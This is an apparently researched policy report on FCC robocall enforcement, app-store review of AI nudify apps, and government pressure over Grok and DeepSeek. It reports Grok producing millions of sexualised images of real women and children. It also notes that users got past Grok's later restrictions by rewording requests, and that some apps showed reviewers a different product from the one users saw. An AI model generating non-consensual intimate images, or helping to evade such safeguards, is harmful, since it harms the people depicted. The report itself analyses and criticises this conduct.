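Robocalls seem to have become less common, but the evidence on fraud is less encouraging. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated 125.2 million robocalls a day in January 2026, 18% fewer than a year earlier (Briefly, *Robocalls drop month-over-month and year-over-year in January*, 2026). That total includes payment reminders and other calls that people often want.

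Complaints are harder to interpret. *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*, from In Compliance, describes a significant decrease in complaints to the FCC, which received 906,622 from 2020 to 2024. But the FTC received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in fiscal year 2025, up from the year before (Pena, 2026, *Robocall complaints rose in FY 2025, biennial report says*). People may complain less because they get fewer calls, or because they have stopped expecting anyone to act.

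Losses reported to the FTC from scams that began with a phone call rose from roughly $850 million in 2023 to roughly $950 million in 2024. Losses can rise while the number of calls falls if fraudsters choose their victims more carefully, and AI voices may make that easier. TNS lists cloned voices of family members and AI-scripted calls from fake tax officials among the scams it tracked in early 2026, but these examples don't show how common such calls are.

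None of these figures isolates the effect of STIR/SHAKEN, because carriers were adopting better blocking software at the same time. The FCC's reviews don't settle the question either. According to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*, the agency's first triennial report found the system effective at authenticating numbers but warned that some companies might be applying the standards incorrectly. Before the second report, INCOMPAS and CCA urged the FCC to assess the system's real-world impact as well as technical authentication.

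As the FCC later cited it, the second triennial report, published in 2025, acknowledged the problem of improper attestations and found that they can make carriers' software block or label the wrong calls. The report also described how signatures help that software and help investigators trace calls. These benefits are more modest than stopping fraud, but they make a more convincing case for the system.

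### From checking numbers to policing carriers

To trace a call, a process known as traceback, the Industry Traceback Group, a private consortium under FCC oversight, asks the victim's phone company which company handed it the call. It then asks each earlier company the same question until it reaches the source. A signature can shorten the process by identifying the originating company immediately. ZipDX told the FCC that the originating company had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks. Traceback works equally well for human and synthetic voices, but it begins only after somebody has noticed the call.

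Phone companies must answer traceback requests within 24 hours, and the FCC now cuts off those that don't. It removes them from the Robocall Mitigation Database, in which every phone company must describe how it prevents illegal calls. Other companies may accept calls only from those in the database, so a removed company can no longer reach American phones.

On 13 November 2026 the FCC removed eight companies that had ignored repeated traceback requests and gave all other carriers two days to block their calls. The agency had removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025 (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). In October it had ordered carriers to block Digital Solutions, which had failed to deal with suspected illegal calls and to correct its certification (Keith, 2026, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*).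 It also banned Mexico IP Phone, which had used deceptive methods (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations*).

Removal has a big advantage over a fine, which the FCC has to collect and which Kramer could ignore even at $6 million. A removed phone company can't ignore the sanction because every other company refuses to take its calls.

However, the number of removals overstates their effect. In December 2024 the FCC began action against more than 2,000 deficient database entries. STI-GA found only 52 possible matches for those companies among the ones authorised to sign calls. By the end of 2025 just seven had lost their signing credentials after losing their database entries. Some of the others had a second entry under the name of an owner or affiliate, while others corrected their paperwork and quickly filed again. Many of these companies were probably careless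 rather than criminal, but a criminal could return the same way.

Fraudsters have also responded by getting real numbers instead of faking them. In December 2025, the FCC said fraudsters were exploiting the growing number of internet phone companies with access to numbers to bypass authentication and traceback (FCC, 2025). It adopted rules requiring more of those companies to certify that they comply with robocall, public-safety and national-security requirements. In November 2026, it voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from obtaining American numbers directly, according to *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026).

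### The proposals of 2026

The FCC is now considering whether to make carriers investigate their customers and each other before accepting calls. In April 2026 it asked for comments on how originating companies should verify their customers, keep the records and check them again later. In May it proposed much more detailed duties for companies that accept calls from an upstream provider.

Under the FCC's May proposal, a carrier would have to collect an upstream provider's bank details, proof of a real business address, and the identity documents of its owners and managers. It would also have to ask about investigations in the past five years and whether another carrier had refused to serve the provider. The carrier would then have to verify the answers, monitor the traffic and act on warning signs. A fraudster could still hide behind a front company, but setting up a new one after each removal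 would take more time and money.

The FCC wants carriers to check each other more strictly than they check ordinary customers because there are far fewer carriers. It counted 10,872 carriers in the database in April 2026, compared with 471 million retail phone connections in the country in June 2024. The stricter checks seem sensible, since a carrier that checks a few dozen suppliers has time to look closely at each.

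The proposal would also tighten the grading rules. A company could no longer give a call level A based on a customer's general promise to use only its own numbers. The company would need to have assigned the number itself or hold a certificate from the company that did, although the FCC is asking whether to accept other evidence. The starting penalty would be $1,000 for each improperly graded call. At that rate, Lingo would have owed almost $4 million for its 3,978 signatures, about four times what it agreed to pay.

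The proposal would also remove an important limit on carriers' responsibility for upstream providers. Carriers currently have to take reasonable and effective steps against a "high volume" of illegal traffic. Under the proposal, they would have to take effective measures to prevent any illegal calls. This would move the standard from something like negligence towards strict liability, and give carriers more reason to refuse small or unfamiliar companies that have done nothing wrong.

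Neither the April nor the May proposal appears to be final. If the FCC adopts the upstream rules, they would take effect at least 12 months after it publishes the final version, so carriers would have no new duties before the second half of 2027. The rules on signing with one's own certificate and on access to numbers are final.

In September 2026 the FCC also asked for comments on a proposed public scorecard of how well phone companies protect consumers from illegal calls (Keith 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). The scorecard might encourage large carriers, which compete for ordinary customers, to block more calls. It is less likely to embarrass a small company that sells mainly to robocallers, and a bad score could help robocallers find that company.

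### Do 25 carriers account for most illegal calls?

If a few carriers are responsible for most illegal calls, regulators could greatly reduce those calls by removing the carriers. ZipDX told the FCC in December 2025 that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 carriers for 90%. Twenty-five is about 0.2% of the companies in the database. The FCC cited the claim as evidence that the "universe of bad actor providers appears identifiable".

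The claim is plausible, but it rests on one company's sample, and nobody seems to have reproduced it with independent data. TransNexus' list of ten prolific signers can't confirm it because it ranks companies by their proportion of robocalls rather than by volume. If ZipDX identified carriers by their signatures, its sample would leave out calls that lost their signatures on older networks, and those calls may come from different carriers.

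The SK Teleco case gives the claim some support. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that other carriers kept accepting SK Teleco's traffic even after repeated tracebacks had alerted them to its role in starting scam calls. In that case, at least, the failure came after investigators had identified the source.

The FCC has removed more than 50 times as many companies as ZipDX named, yet illegal calls continue. This casts some doubt on ZipDX's claim but doesn't refute it, because many of the removed companies may have carried little illegal traffic. Callers could also move to other carriers when theirs are removed. If half of them did, removing all 25 carriers would reduce illegal calls by 40% rather than 80%, which would still be a large reduction for 25 investigations.

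### Can carriers police callers who pay them?

Carriers earn money from the calls they are supposed to stop. Numeracle argued to the FCC that originating carriers should not verify callers because they "are compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity." Numeracle sells identity checks, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the FCC largely accepts the premise. It says the desire for revenue deters some carriers from doing even basic checks on the companies they serve.

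The FCC's May proposal would make bad traffic expensive by setting a starting penalty of $2,500 for each call that results from a failure to check an upstream provider. Suppose a carrier earns one cent on an illegal call. The expected penalty would exceed that revenue if the FCC penalised and collected on more than one such call in 250,000.

The threat of FCC fines should work on a large carrier with assets and a reputation. It will have much less effect on a company set up to carry scam calls, whose owner is willing to abandon it. If a company refuses to pay, the FCC also has to win a jury trial. For companies set up to carry scam calls, the threat has to come from the carriers they connect to, which also earn money from the traffic. Large carriers that deliver calls to their own subscribers probably have the best incentives to stop scam calls, since annoyed subscribers can leave.

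Independent identity checks, Numeracle's alternative, would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because carriers that could choose their checker might choose a lenient one. The signing system may already have a similar problem. FCC staff have heard anecdotally that some certification authorities issue a disproportionate number of certificates to companies that grade calls improperly, and the FCC has asked for better evidence.

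### Relay services for disabled callers

Stricter authentication can harm lawful callers who do not fit its categories. People who are deaf or have difficulty speaking often use a relay service. In a video relay call, for example, the caller signs to an interpreter, who speaks to the person at the other end. A phone company separate from the relay company usually places the outgoing call, so it isn't obvious who should vouch for the number.

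Relay companies told the FCC that they are not phone companies in the ordinary sense and cannot get signing credentials. Convo, which serves deaf customers, said its phone company planned to grade its users' calls at level C, and that Convo had no commercially feasible way to prevent this. Hamilton Relay said phone companies gave its calls different grades because they interpreted the rules differently.

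Software is more likely to block a call or label it as spam if the call has a low grade. In TransNexus' July figures, about 91% of level C calls were not robocalls, so a carrier that blocked everything at that level would stop roughly ten other calls for each robocall. Relay users would be among those affected, even though the FCC certifies many relay companies and their users must register and show they are eligible.

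Sorenson, another relay company, suggested requiring phone companies to give level A to calls from certified video and captioning services. Convo proposed letting certified relay companies obtain their own signing credentials. The FCC worries that criminals might exploit an exemption, but this risk looks manageable because there are few certified companies and the FCC already audits them. The FCC has not yet decided. It is also considering whether to protect calls to and from the 988 suicide and crisis line, because its current exceptions name only 911.

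### Singapore's registry of text-message senders

Singapore has tried a simpler approach for text messages. Texts from businesses there often display a name instead of a number, and fraudsters could use the same name. In December 2021 and January 2022, fake messages sent under the name of the bank OCBC appeared in the same conversation as the bank's real ones. About 790 customers lost a total of S$13.7 million.

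Singapore set up a registry of sender names in March 2022 and made it compulsory in January 2023. An organisation must prove its identity and register a name before using it. Phones show messages from unregistered names under the label "Likely-SCAM". The recipient doesn't have to understand grades, and the sender's phone company doesn't have to decide how much to trust its customer.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority, Singapore's telecoms regulator, reported that scam cases involving text messages fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because the starting quarter included the first wave of OCBC fraud. Registration was also still voluntary. Total scam cases reported to the police rose from about 24,000 in 2021 to about 46,600 in 2023, as fraudsters used messaging apps, social media and other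 channels. The registry seems to have done much more to prevent text-message scams than to prevent scams in general. Singapore has since added a scheme that can require banks and phone companies to pay for some losses.

American carriers could not easily copy the registry for voice calls. Singapore can treat an unregistered name as suspicious because legitimate businesses have a clear way to register, and ordinary people text from numbers, which the registry does not cover. If American carriers had put a similar label on every unsigned call, they would have labeled almost 46% of the calls in TransNexus' July sample, and most of those calls were presumably lawful.

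## Can app stores keep harmful AI apps out?

App stores can keep out many harmful AI apps, but Apple and Google have removed nudify apps mostly after journalists, campaigners or officials pointed them out. In principle, a store has much more control than a phone company because it can test an app before anyone downloads it, has a contract with the developer, and can cut off the developer's sales. But an app that passes review may behave differently later, and an ordinary photo editor may generate nude images of people because its developer never added a filter.

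### How the stores review apps and earn money from them

To sell an iPhone app, a developer sends it to Apple with a description and contact details, and Apple reviews it before listing it. Apple sometimes wants further evidence, such as regulatory clearance for an app that works with medical hardware (*App Review*). Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) make developers responsible for everything in their apps. Google also reviews apps before listing them on Google Play.

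Apple's and Google's app stores take up to 30% of in-app purchases, such as subscriptions, according to *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, a January 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, which monitors large technology companies. The stores also process those payments and sell advertisements in their search results. This gives them several ways to stop a nudify app, but they also earn money from the ones they miss.

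Google Play bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a joke. Until October 2026, Apple relied on broader bans on "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and on content that is "just plain creepy". Reviewers can easily apply either company's rules to an app that advertises undressing people. If the listing instead describes making funny memes or trying on clothes, reviewers have to test the app the way someone trying to misuse it would to find out what it does with a photograph of a real person.

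### Three rounds of tests

In January the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", and added apps from a list that CNBC shared. Its researchers tested the apps with AI-generated photographs of clothed women who do not exist. They asked image and video generators to undress the women, and asked face-swapping apps to put the women's faces on naked bodies. They used only free features, and where an app had none, they looked at the templates it offered to paying users.

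The group counted 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could show a woman naked, partly naked or in minimal clothing such as a bikini. Because 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. After the group gave both companies its list, Google removed 31 apps. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28, though the group counted 27.

Many of these apps had an ordinary purpose. DreamFace, which makes talking avatars and lip-sync videos, had more than 10 million downloads, and its terms of service banned explicit content. The app still produced a topless video of the test figure. AI Dress Up, an app for trying on clothes, warned that it had detected adult content but offered to show it anyway. Its Polish developer agreed that the app should not do this and quickly released a stricter Android version.

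The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published in April, examines whether the stores lead people to nudify apps. Using new accounts, the researchers entered seven search terms and tested the top ten results for each. Of the apps that came up, 18 of 46 in Apple's store and 20 of 49 on Google Play could undress women or show them in minimal clothing.

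Advertising made the problem worse. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for a nudify app, and Apple sells and places all the advertising in its store. Two of the Google searches produced a row of dozens of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. Both stores also suggested new search terms as the researchers typed, some of which led to more nudify apps. Google had reason to expect problems with its ads, since 404 Media had reported in 2024 that Google showed promoted results to people searching for "undress apps".

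Apple removed 15 apps after the April investigation and declined to comment. Google removed seven, and its spokesman said it had suspended many of the apps and was still investigating.

In the autumn, the Tech Transparency Project set up two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old American boy, and turned on parental controls for one of each pair (*How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify*, 2026). Researchers entered 14 search terms and tested the first 15 apps for each. Both stores now blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", all of which had worked in April. Ordinary terms such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor" still worked, and the four accounts could reach 135 nudify apps between them.

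Parental controls made little difference, largely because both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps. Google had said in April that the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings on Google Play. With the controls on, a parent account had to approve each download, so a real parent might have refused some of the apps. But a parent who saw that an app was rated suitable for a young child would have had little reason to refuse it.

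In response, Google said it does not allow apps that let users "nudify images of people" and had suspended apps that broke its rules. Apple said it bans nudify apps and removes developers who add such features after review.

### What the $3.9 billion counts

The three investigations produced very different totals for downloads and revenue, all based on data from AppMagic, an app analytics firm.

| Investigation | Nudify apps found | Downloads | Revenue |
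|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 55 on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store | 705 million | $117 million |
| April 2026 | 20 on Google Play and 18 in Apple's store | 483 million | $122 million |
| October 2026 | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The $3.9 billion is the worldwide revenue of all 135 apps from everything they sell, not the stores' own income. Sherman (2026) wrote in an opinion article, *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, that Apple and Google had made this amount. If the figure is what users paid, the stores' cut of up to 30% would be at most about $1.2 billion.

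The total also includes a great deal of lawful use. It counts all the revenue from any app that can undress someone, even if nearly all its customers pay to retouch holiday photos. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) points out that the October count even includes apps that could add a bikini or lingerie but did not produce nudity. Nobody seems to know how much of the money came from people making sexual images.

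Most of the increase since January probably comes from a wider search rather than business growth. The January apps had earned an average of about $1.8 million each, and the October apps about $29 million each. The October search terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which would bring up some of the largest general-purpose apps in either store. The wider search also affects the download totals.

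The number of apps is better evidence than the revenue, although developers dispute what should count. Kindroid, a companion app that showed a test figure in a bikini but refused to show her topless, told the group that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". A lawyer for Reface, a face-swapping app with bikini templates, said Google had investigated it after the January report and found it complied with every policy. A bikini picture made without consent can still humiliate the person in it, but a count that combines apps that make such pictures with apps that make nudes does not show how many clearly break the stores' rules.

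### Face-swapping apps without safeguards

Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown universities used a narrower definition. They found 420 face-swapping apps in the two stores and tested whether 155 of them would put a person's face on a nude image, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026). Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reports that 109 of the 155 did so, or 70%. Another 16 refused some attempts but not others.

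None of the apps openly advertised itself as a nudify app. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that the underlying AI models were not designed to avoid this use and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. This suggests that many of the developers were careless rather than malicious.

The remaining 30 apps presumably refused every attempt, so a developer can sell a face-swapping app without allowing this. Some developers have also improved their apps under pressure. By April, DreamFace and the face-swapping app RemakeFace no longer made the nude images they had made in January, although both still put women in bikinis. For apps like these, a store can reduce the harm without removing the product, and lawful users lose very little.

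### Apps that showed reviewers something else

Other developers set out to deceive the stores. In November 2026, the research nonprofit AI Forensics and the magazine WIRED described a network of more than 400 apps and web domains. According to *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026), the apps claimed to offer services including language lessons, pet portraits and workout coaching. They showed the stores' reviewers a different product from the one some users saw.

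AI Forensics found records of 444 apps in the network, but that figure can exaggerate its size because the apps were not all on sale at the same time. On 11 September, 27 were on Google Play and 21 were in Apple's store, according to 林's (2026) report for a Taiwanese news site, *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*. But AI Forensics also identified more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms since January that fitted the network's pattern, so its operators were spending heavily to find customers.

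Apple said that the apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that their developers later replaced the approved content with pornography. It removed 19 apps after receiving a list of the domains involved. Google had already removed most of these apps from its store when WIRED contacted it, and did not comment.

Even a careful one-time review can't catch this kind of deception, because the prohibited product isn't in the app when the reviewer checks it. Many apps load their text, pictures and AI features from the developer's computers whenever someone opens them, as news apps must to show new stories. After the store approves such an app, the developer can change much of what users see without submitting a new version.

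Even honest developers may not know what their apps can produce when they rent an AI model from another company. In April the Tech Transparency Project found that an app called Uncensored AI would undress a test figure. Its developer said he was using Grok and "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He then tightened the settings. An app like this could also become less safe if the supplier changes the model, even if the developer does nothing.

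### Who finds the apps

Most of the known removals followed a report from outside.

| Date in 2026 | Who identified the apps | Apple's response | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project and CNBC | Removed 27 or 28 | Removed 31 |
| April | Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg News | Removed 15 | Removed 7 |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney | Removed 3 of 8 and warned four developers | Removed all 5 |
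| November | AI Forensics and WIRED | Removed 19 | Had removed most before WIRED asked |

Google's early removals from the AI Forensics network are the best sign that a store can find such apps without help, though somebody may have reported them privately. Google also said in July it had suspended hundreds of apps with nudify features. That figure would be more useful if Google said how many of the apps it had found itself.

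The table probably makes the stores look worse than they are. When a reviewer rejects a nudify app, it never appears in the store, so outside researchers can't count it. Their tests show that many apps get through, but not what share of nudify apps the stores stop. To work that out, researchers would need Apple and Google to publish how many they reject.

The outside researchers had no special access. They searched for obvious terms, downloaded the top results and asked the apps to undress someone. Apple and Google could have done the same at any time, and it is hard to see why they had not by April, three months after the first investigation.

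Removing an app also comes too late for people shown in pictures users have already made, and it does not stop existing users from making more. In October the Tech Transparency Project found that apps the stores had removed still worked on its test phones.

### San Francisco's letters and Apple's new rules

On 16 July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps from its store and Google remove five. The apps mainly advertised face swapping. Chiu accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography because they hosted the apps, processed the payments and took a share of the proceeds. He gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply and said the city could otherwise seek at least $25,000 for each violation.

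Google removed all five apps. Apple removed three, said it was closing their developers' accounts, and told four other developers to fix their apps or face removal. Chiu had also asked both stores to stop processing payments for the developers and to run regular reviews to keep replacement apps out. The city does not appear to have sued either company since then.

Apple changed its rules twice in 2026. In June it warned that it could remove apps whose developers had no plan for dealing with content violations, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). The October change dealt directly with nudify apps. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, describes two main parts:

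- Guideline 1.2, on moderating content, now expressly covers intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. Apps must actively prevent and remove them or leave the store.
- A new guideline, 2.5.19, covers apps that pretend to have a different purpose during review and add a feature such as nudification afterwards. Apple can remove the app and also expel its developer.

Apple announced these rules three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. Apple may already have been drafting them, but outside pressure probably influenced the timing.

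Sherman, of the campaign group UltraViolet Action, argues that the change is only a minimum, because Apple's existing rules already banned these apps. She has a point, but the new wording is still an improvement. The developer of a photo editor that never advertises undressing now has a clear duty to prevent it, and can't reply that a rule against "creepy" content was too vague to follow. However, Apple could already remove such apps, and the new rules don't commit it to testing them more often.

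Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the new rules yet. The apps that AI Forensics found had entered the store before the rules changed. A simple test would be to repeat the October searches in a few months with the same terms and accounts.

Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján wrote to Apple, Google and Meta on 18 November. They questioned the stores' ability to "identify repeat offenders, disrupt coordinated networks, and monitor apps after approval", according to Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). These are better questions than asking how many apps a store has removed, because the network had reached customers despite both stores' reviews. The letters impose no new duty, but Sherman notes that the senators' party will soon control the Senate.

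### Testing apps after approval

Better enforcement by the stores would help most with people who would not look for nudify tools elsewhere. Chad Steel, a researcher at George Mason University, doubts that many teenagers are in this group. He told Claims Journal that many already know how to find such services through websites or messaging apps (*Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says*, 2026). In a survey he led, more than half of the 557 American teenagers said they had used a nudify tool on a picture of themselves or someone else. Still, a store that stops selling and advertising these apps removes an easy way for new users to find them.

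Regularly testing general-purpose apps from careless developers would take little work. The Cornell and Georgetown researchers found 420 face-swapping apps. If each test took 15 minutes, a store could test all of them every month in about 1,260 hours a year, less than one full-time job. Testing photo editors and video generators would add to these hours, but the store could concentrate on the most popular ones. It could also require developers to submit their own test results, much as Apple already asks for regulatory clearance for apps that work with medical hardware.

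Disguised apps are harder to catch. If an app shows its prohibited features at random in one session out of ten, a single test has a 10% chance of finding them, and 20 separate tests have an 88% chance. But if the app always hides those features from the store's testers, more tests by the same people will not find them. The store therefore needs tests that resemble ordinary use, as well as other sources of information. Advertisements are a promising source, because an operator who wants customers has to tell them what the app really does.

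### Checking who the developers are

Identity checks would do little about an established company with a badly filtered photo editor, since the store already knows the company's identity. They would be more useful against developers who come back under another name, since Apple achieves little by expelling a developer if the same people can open a new account the next day. Phone companies removed from the FCC's database have sometimes returned in a similar way.

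The stores could check contact details more carefully. When the Tech Transparency Project emailed the developers of several apps, including Movely, which Apple had advertised in its search results, the emails bounced. A store could suspend an app whose developer nobody can reach, though a working address does not prove that a developer is honest.

App stores may learn more from connections between apps than from identity documents, which criminals can borrow or fake. AI Forensics linked the 444 apps through data on related websites, and Apple found 19 to remove once it had the domains. A store that catches one disguised app could look for others that share its domains, payment details or code. The search would have to cover many accounts. Meta told WIRED that it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and other assets linked to the network's domains, and had blocked 209 apps from advertising.

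### What liability would change

Fines would change the stores' behaviour only if they exceeded what the stores earn from nudify apps. WonderSnap, a video generator that made a topless video in the January tests, had earned about $50,000, so the store's share was at most $15,000, less than San Francisco's minimum penalty of $25,000. DreamFace had earned about $1 million, and the store's share of up to $300,000 is much more than one minimum penalty. If each of the 13 apps in Chiu's letters counted as one violation, the minimum total would be $325,000, too small to matter to either app store company. The total could be far larger if a court counted every sale or every image as a violation.

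The type of liability app stores face matters as much as the amount. Making them liable only for harmful apps they knew about would change little, since they mostly wait for outside reports already. Under strict liability, which applies whether or not they knew, they might reject every face-swapping app from a small developer, including those that already block nude images.

A duty to take reasonable care would probably work better. It could require a store to test popular image apps regularly, act on the results and look for related apps whenever it finds a disguised one. American courts might not allow such a duty without a new law, because stores could argue that Section 230 protects them from liability for other people's apps.

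## Can a store or host discipline an app too large to remove easily?

Apple and Google lose almost nothing by removing an obscure nudify app, but removing an app with millions of users costs them revenue, angers customers and may lead to a lawsuit. Both stores came under pressure to remove Grok, DeepSeek and TikTok. TikTok is the only one they clearly removed against its owner's wishes, and they did so after Congress threatened them with penalties that could have reached billions of dollars. But Apple appears to have got some changes to Grok just by threatening to remove it.

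### The flood of Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. It has its own app and website, and an account on Musk's social network X that replies to users in public. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the company gave all users tools to generate and edit images. Users could ask Grok to undress a woman in a photograph or put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly.

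Requests surged after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

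The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images, but it also counted men and children and covered two more days. It classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Its definition included people in underwear or swimwear, so the total isn't a count of nudes. The group also estimated that more than 23,000 images showed children, but it based this on only 101 images in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Both studies counted images, not victims, so they don't support Sherman's figure of 3.5 million people.

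### Did Apple's threat change Grok?

On 9 January three Democratic senators told Apple and Google to remove X and Grok "until X's policy violations are addressed", as Broadband Breakfast's *Apple, Google Pressured to Ban Musk’s X, Grok Apps* reported. Neither company did so, and Apple said little in public. Months later, NBC News obtained Apple's private response, a letter it had sent the senators on 30 January.

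According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple found X and Grok in breach of its rules and demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". Apple then decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not, so it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. It approved a later version of Grok. Google doesn't appear to have disclosed any similar action.

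Several governments were putting pressure on the company at the same time.

| Date in 2026 | Outside pressure | Changes to Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 2–8 January | French ministers complain to prosecutors; Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacts X | X limits image creation by Grok's X account to paying users |
| 9–14 January | The senators write to the stores; Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom and California open investigations | X says the account will no longer show real people in revealing clothing |
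| 15–30 January | The Philippines blocks Grok; California and a group of other states demand changes; Apple describes its threat in its letter | xAI changes the Grok app enough for Apple to approve it |

The senators' letter can't have caused the first restriction, because X introduced it a day earlier. Apple may have contacted xAI by then, but it hasn't published the date. The second restriction followed two national blocks and two new investigations, so we can't tell how much Apple contributed to it.

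The Grok app is better evidence of Apple's influence, because X's restrictions did not apply to it. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues reported that the Grok app and website still let people make sexual images in private. If Apple approved the app after that date, Apple's threat probably helped cause further changes. An earlier approval would mean that Apple accepted an app that still had a serious problem. Apple had no direct control over the website.

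The national blocks put pressure on the whole service. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute for international studies, notes that the authorities in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines presented their restrictions as conditional and corrective. All three restored access within about three weeks. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reports that Indonesia did so after X committed in writing to prevent abuse, and that the ministry said it could review the decision at any time. These governments got promises about as quickly as Apple got its changes.

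The changes reduced the problem but did not end it. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* reports that NBC News found far fewer images in April than in January, but still documented dozens of cases within a month. Some users got around the restrictions by asking for towels or sports bras instead of bikinis. Apple continued to offer the app.

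### The lawsuits over Grok

Formal enforcement has been slower. By October Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken its duties but had not announced a decision. The European Commission was also still investigating in December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service without assessing Grok in any of them.

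Private plaintiffs began suing in January. One class action accused xAI of failing to build in safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits against SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence under their consumer-protection laws.

The states accuse the companies of removing ordinary safeguards to attract users and then misleading the public about the protections that remained. In its complaint, Virginia cites Grok's published instruction to "assume good intent" and argues that limiting image generation to paying users "simply made that generation profitable". It wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, the return of any profits and an order against further violations. The company told the Associated Press that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways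 to misuse the tool, and that those people should face prosecution.

The company has also tried to hold a user responsible, suing a South Carolina man in July for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. This was its first such case, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). The man may well be liable, but that doesn't answer the states' complaint about how the company designed and advertised Grok.

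The state suits treat the business as both a model developer and a distributor. This could help the states if the company invokes Section 230, because they can point to its own product and promises as well as what users posted. The states also want to penalise X for helping spread the images. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), almost 30% of the images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found were still on X at least a week after someone had flagged them.

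### DeepSeek and the European privacy complaint

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose chatbot app reached the top of Apple's download chart in January 2025. Data-protection authorities soon questioned how the company handled users' personal information, which it stored in China. They were concerned about privacy rather than harmful output.

| Authority | What it did in 2025 | What happened to the app | What happened to web access |
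|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Asked DeepSeek about its data on 28 January, then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data | Disappeared from both stores on 29 January | Reportedly continued at first |
| South Korea | Recommended that DeepSeek suspend its service while it improved its privacy practices | DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February and resumed them on 28 April | Continued |
| Berlin | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June | No public sign that either store removed it | Continued |

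It was unclear at the time who had withdrawn DeepSeek's app in Italy. DeepSeek told the Italian authority that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it. In South Korea, DeepSeek agreed to stop new downloads, but people who already had the app could keep using it. The Korean authority later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. DeepSeek then revised its privacy policy and returned to the stores.

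Berlin's request was a harder test because DeepSeek had refused to cooperate. In May, the city's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, had asked the company to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers, and it did none of these. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so a fine would have been difficult to collect.

Kamp turned instead to Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a hosting service of illegal content. The service must review the notice carefully and tell the sender its decision, but the notice is not a removal order. A service that does nothing can lose its safe harbour, but only if the notice is clear enough for a careful company to recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination".

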